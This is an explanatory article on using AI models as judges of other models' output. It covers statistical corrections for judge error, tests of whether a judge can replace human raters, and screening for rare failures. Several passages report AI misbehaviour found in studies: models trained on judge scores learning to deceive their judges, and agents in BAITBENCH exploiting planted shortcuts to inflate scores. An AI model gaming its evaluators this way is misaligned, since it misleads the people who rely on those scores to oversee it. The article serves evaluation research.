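A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning had an agreement of 0.88 (Krippendorff's alpha) with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers. Models trained on scores from such judges mostly reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Using larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request raised its alpha to 0.90, but the models trained on its scores still showed the same pattern.

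Researchers had already seen this pattern in reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and provide the scores used to train many chatbots. Gao and colleagues described it in 2023, and Liu and colleagues borrowed their design.

A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had a slightly lower alpha, 0.86, but the models trained with this smaller judge kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. One of them, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to deceive judges instead of answering the request. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, still preferred that model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The agreement figures of 0.86 to 0.90 did not predict either outcome.

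Some judges wrongly favour models' writing over experts' even before training starts. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), judges compared expert-written sections of academic papers with versions by models such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8, and preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Training on their verdicts would therefore reward more of the same writing. Rubrics fitted to expert-written sections reversed the preference on new papers, so they can distinguish expert writing from a model's, but a model trained on them could still learn to imitate the surface features of expert writing.

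### Testing a system after optimisation

The simplest precaution is to run the final test with a different evaluator that makes different mistakes. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET-22 to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese translations of each text. The chosen translations averaged 88.4 on COMET-22, compared with 87.2 for the system's usual output. They also scored better on MetricX, but their chrF score was lower, at 39.8 compared with 43.2. Results with model judges were similar. When Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET-22 and chrF scores both fell.

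These disagreements don't show which evaluator is right, because a better translation can share fewer characters with the reference. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that trained metrics overrated translations chosen using the same metric or another trained metric. A higher MetricX score is therefore weak evidence that a COMET-tuned system has improved.

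Translations chosen using several metrics together did better in human evaluation than those chosen using one, but a metric used for choosing can no longer serve as an independent test. Pombal and colleagues offer a correction that needs no human ratings. It learns from untuned systems how a metric affected by tuning relates to other metrics, then uses those other metrics to predict the tuned system's score. On 2024 WMT data, the corrected scores ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs, but the method needs other metrics that the tuning has affected less.

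New human ratings are a stronger test of an evaluator if they cover outputs produced after optimisation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models on a judge's scores and used an evaluation judge to measure harmful behaviour. Its three authors then rated 150 of the resulting responses without seeing the evaluation judge's scores. The evaluation judge agreed with the average of two raters nearly as well as the third rater did, with an alpha of 0.79 compared with 0.81. It rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the raters did, so the study uses its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

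People can rate only some of the systems, though. In 2025, WMT's organisers used the automatic ranking to pick about 18 translation systems per language pair for human evaluation, and the automatic ranking was final for the rest. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

An evaluator's taste matters less when the outcome can be checked, such as whether a factual question was answered correctly, but a model often does the checking. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on factual questions with known answers, and warns that a weak judge may accept long wrong answers and so reward them in training.

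AI agents can inflate even a score that a program calculates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as near-duplicate examples that leak information into the test. An agent that exploits them can score highly without building a model that works on new data. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decide whether an agent took the shortcut, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. Each judge matched a person's label on 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases.

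## Checking and correcting a judge with a human-rated sample

A developer with 10,000 answers scored by an AI judge can often afford to have people rate a few hundred of them. Those ratings show how the judge errs, and a short calculation can then remove much of the error from the judge's average score. They can also show whether the judge is good enough to replace a human rater.

### Correcting a pass rate

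Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, here 0.90, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 0.60. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the judge passes 54 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so it reports a pass rate of 70%. The calculation also runs backwards:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

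With these numbers, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that a raw pass rate can be too high or too low. The judge in this example overrates systems that are right less than 80% of the time and underrates those that are right more often, so it makes weak and strong systems look more alike.

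People estimate the two error rates by marking a sample of the answers that the judge has marked, so chance errors in that sample carry over to the corrected rate. Suppose people mark 200 answers and find 120 of them right. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, this judge's corrected rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, even with unlimited judged answers. The 200 human marks alone would give a more precise estimate, with a margin of 7 points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the corrected rate's margin would shrink to about 3 points.

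A weak judge can still be useful if the developer reuses the correction on later systems, which need no new human ratings as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when a new system gets a different share of answers right, provided the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether an answer is right.

### When error rates differ between systems

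That condition fails if family bias makes the judge more lenient with a related model. Suppose a second system is also right 60% of the time, but the judge's specificity on its answers is only 0.40. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so the system scores 78%. Correcting that score with the first system's error rates gives 76%. The two systems are equally accurate, but their raw scores differ by 8 points and their corrected scores differ by 16.

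The gap doubles because the formula divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.50 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The lower J is, the more a shared correction magnifies any favouritism.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so their true accuracies were known. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

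| Source of the estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true lead) | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate (explained below) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge ranked the better model lower, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake far worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the 95% confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The correction divides by the judge's J, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies chance errors. The judge, Mistral Large, is not related to either model, so a judge's error rates can differ between systems without family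 bias.

Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each system before using a shared correction. A clear difference in J rules out sharing, but a shared correction can still mislead when no clear difference is found. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

### Prediction-powered estimation

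Another method corrects the judge's average directly. Suppose a judge's scores for 2,000 answers average 78. People rate a random 100 of these answers, and their ratings average 66, while the judge's scores for the same 100 average 75. The judge's scores for this sample are 9 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 78 − 9 = 69.

The result is 3 points above the human average because the judge scored the rated answers 3 points lower than the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual. A noisy judge's hint deserves less trust, so the full method gives it a weight $\lambda$. With $\bar Y$ for the human average, $\bar F$ for the judge's averages, $n$ rated answers and $N$ answers in all:

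$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{rated}}\right) \qquad \frac{\text{variance with the judge}}{\text{variance without it}} = 1 - r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the 69 above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The ratio on the right holds for the best weight, which is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores.

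When unrated answers far outnumber rated ones, the variance is multiplied by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the same precision requires a fraction $r^2$ fewer human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, from 400 to 300, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about four fifths, from 400 to 76.

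Scoring everything 15 points too high or compressing scores into a narrow range doesn't make a judge less useful here, because neither fault changes its correlation with the human ratings. A negative correlation also helps, because the weight can be negative. With a fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is.

For the pass-or-fail judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, the correlation with human marks is 0.53. With this judge, the same 200 human marks give a margin of error of 6 points, compared with 7 without the judge and 11 with the Rogan-Gladen formula, but the method needs new human ratings for every system.

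A prediction-powered estimate can still be wrong if the human-rated sample is unrepresentative by chance. In Fiedler's biology test, the estimate had the right sign but was 10 points too high, and its confidence interval did not include the true lead. Because the judge was so weak, the estimate depended almost entirely on the answers with known marks, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those.

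### Which evaluators save the most ratings

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to six sets of translations from WMT's 2022 to 2024 contests. To compare two systems, they subtracted one system's human score from the other's on each passage, did the same with the evaluator's scores, and correlated the two sets of differences. They squared this correlation for each pair of systems and averaged the results to get the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means a developer needs about 40% fewer human-rated passages.

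To test the method, they treated all the human ratings in a set as the truth and repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated passages and 800 unrated ones. Adding BLEU gave narrower confidence intervals than human ratings alone, and adding the trained metric MetricX narrowed them much more.

They also tried GEMBA, Kocmi and Federmann's model judge. On its own, GEMBA gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Scoring more passages can't fix this, because it reduces chance error but not the judge's bias. Combining GEMBA with human ratings gave intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

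The saving ratio ranks evaluators similarly to Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) and quite differently from the system-level statistics. A developer who has some human ratings should therefore prefer an evaluator that scores individual passages well, even if another is better at ranking systems without human ratings.

Gao and colleagues' data predate the newest judges, but squaring the 2026 WMT figures for PDP suggests rough savings of about 54% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 37% with COMET-22 and 25% with BERTScore. These estimates are probably too high, because PDP pools all pairs of systems, so an evaluator also scores higher for detecting that one system is much worse than another.

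People should rate the same passages for both systems. When they rated different passages, the variance of the prediction-powered comparison rose by 11% to 167%, depending on the data. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when the rated sample is small, and they recommend a permutation test for such samples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds that the rated items must be drawn at random, and that the developer should tune the judge's prompt on other data. Its cutoff for a usable judge is a squared correlation of 0.2, which seems too strict where judging is cheap. At the prices Popov and colleagues reported, a judge with a squared correlation of 0.2 would save about $900 on 1,000 professional ratings, while using GPT-5.4 to judge 10,000 translations would cost about $85.

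### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Both corrections assume that people will keep rating samples. A researcher who wants to hand the rating over to a model needs a yes-or-no decision instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for making it:

1. At least three people rate the same items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge rates them too.
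2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge came closer to the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. A significance test checks whether the judge's share of items falls short of the person's by less than a set allowance. The allowance is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.20 for experts, because a judge saves more money when it replaces an expert.
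4. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 200 items the judge is closer on 40, an expert is closer on 60, and they tie on 100. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 70% and the expert's is 80%. The shortfall of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.20, so the judge passes against this expert despite doing worse. The same proportions on 100 items would be too little evidence for a pass. A pass means that the judge is good enough for its price. The allowance is largest for experts, whose work is often where mistakes do the most harm, so a hospital might reasonably set a smaller one.

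Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, all since superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two could not process images. The table shows which models passed with a plain prompt.

| What the raters did | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | All six |
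| Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | All but Mistral |
| Answer yes-or-no questions on climate articles | 4 trained | All but Mistral |
| Name the relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | GPT-4o, Gemini Pro |
| Rate the quality of prompts, some of them machine-written | 13 trained | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Score images of skin lesions | 6 trained | Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini |
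| Describe tangram pictures | 50 crowdworkers | Gemini Flash |
| Assess chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Compare two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | None |
| Rate machine-written summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | None |

Only the last three tasks involve judging chatbots' replies or machine-written summaries, and only one of those had any passes. Most of the passes came from labelling tasks such as sentiment, so they provide little evidence about whether models can replace people as judges of quality.

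Adding four rated examples to the prompt helped on the summaries. With them, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average over repeated draws of 100 items. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' scores into line with the range the experts used. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

A judge can give scores close to people's without being good at telling good work from bad. On the summaries, with the plain prompt, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 62% of items, while GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some scores being far more common than others, which lets a judge stay close to people by giving the common score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic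 grading, points out that the test also measures agreement with the group rather than correctness.

The procedure needs the same people to rate every item, but crowdworkers often rate a few items and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and calculates alpha again. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56. The judge passes if at least 95% of the draws stay within this limit. With enough items, the test wrongly passes an unsuitable judge at most 5% of the time.

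In simulations, where the researchers knew whether the judge was noisier than the human raters, this version made more correct decisions than the 2025 test, and about 100 items were often enough. They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets, including 11 that the 2025 test could not handle. With step-by-step prompts, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. It passed in 95 combinations when each model used the best of five prompting methods for each dataset. Some of the extra passes may be luck, because each additional attempt is another chance to pass wrongly. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another would reduce this risk.

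### Screening for rare failures

A judge that looks for rare failures can be accurate on nearly every item and still waste most of a reviewer's time. If a share $b$ of replies is faulty, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the faulty replies and a share $f$ of the sound ones, then the precision, meaning the share of flags that are real, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is faulty, and the judge catches every faulty reply but also flags 1% of the sound ones. Among 100,000 replies, it flags 100 faulty ones and 999 sound ones. It judges about 99% of the replies correctly, but only about 9% of the replies it flags are faulty. If it flagged only 0.1% of the sound replies, that share would rise to about 50%.

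MagicSchool, whose AI tools for schools are used by millions of teachers, ran into this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or praising work too much. Over six months, the company's judges made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second model disagreed with 94% of those reports.

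The team made three changes. It ran most judges several times on the same reply, up to five, and flagged the reply only if every run found a failure. It picked the best model for each kind of failure. It rewrote many rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted.

On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. The 21 judges made about 52,000 checks on these cases, and the share that produced false flags fell from 7.6% to 0.09%. Real failures turned up in less than 0.1% of checks, so false flags far outnumbered them at the old rate.

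The new judges might have raised fewer flags because they were missing real failures. To check, the team wrote 570 blatant failures, and the new judges caught them all. Before the changes, the judge for mathematical errors had caught only 73% of the blatant failures in its set. The test did not measure how well the judges catch moderate failures, which are more likely to be missed when every run has to agree. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk because these judges only help the team decide what to fix, and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

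The 49% is probably optimistic for new material, because the team tuned the judges on the same invented cases. The team also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the first and people alone for the second. The study doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Repeated runs remove only errors that vary between runs, and some judges barely vary. For example, running the judge in Im's customer-service test five times would have changed little.

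### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output and treat large swings in the results as a sign of a vague rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, it recommends using several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models scoring the same output.

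The comparison with experts is the most important of these checks. Im's judge would have passed the first check easily but failed the second, with a kappa of about 0.07.

Using two models as judges is a weaker safeguard. Google suggests that comparing them can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, but two judges that share a mistake will still agree. As Lagonsin describes it, the advice covers how to find a judge's faults but not how to correct a score it has already produced.

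### When a correction stops working

A correction can fail if the judge changes. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the drop came from the judge, not the product. Any error rates estimated for the old model would not have applied to the new one. A developer who has kept the human-rated answers can estimate the new error rates without more human ratings, by having the new judge score the same answers.

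A developer who uses the judge on a different kind of answer needs new human ratings. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on short factual answers, but its specificity falls to 0.60 on long ones. If 60% of the long answers are right, the judge will mark 70% as right. Correcting that figure with the short-answer rates gives 75%, which is even further from the truth. Prediction-powered estimates have the same weakness if the rated answers are not a random sample of those being scored. Ratings of answers that customers complained about would therefore be unsuitable, as would ratings from before the developer trained the system on the judge's scores.

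Correcting a judge with human ratings does not remove the raters' own bias. If people overrate long answers by five points, the corrected average for long answers will also be five points too high. In Narayanan's comparison, the judge followed the experts' ratings of summaries but not the crowdworkers', and even a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap between the two. A prediction-powered estimate would therefore save some expert ratings but almost no crowdworker ratings. Both groups' ratings would give statistically valid estimates, but of different opinions, so a developer has to decide whose opinion counts before collecting the sample.
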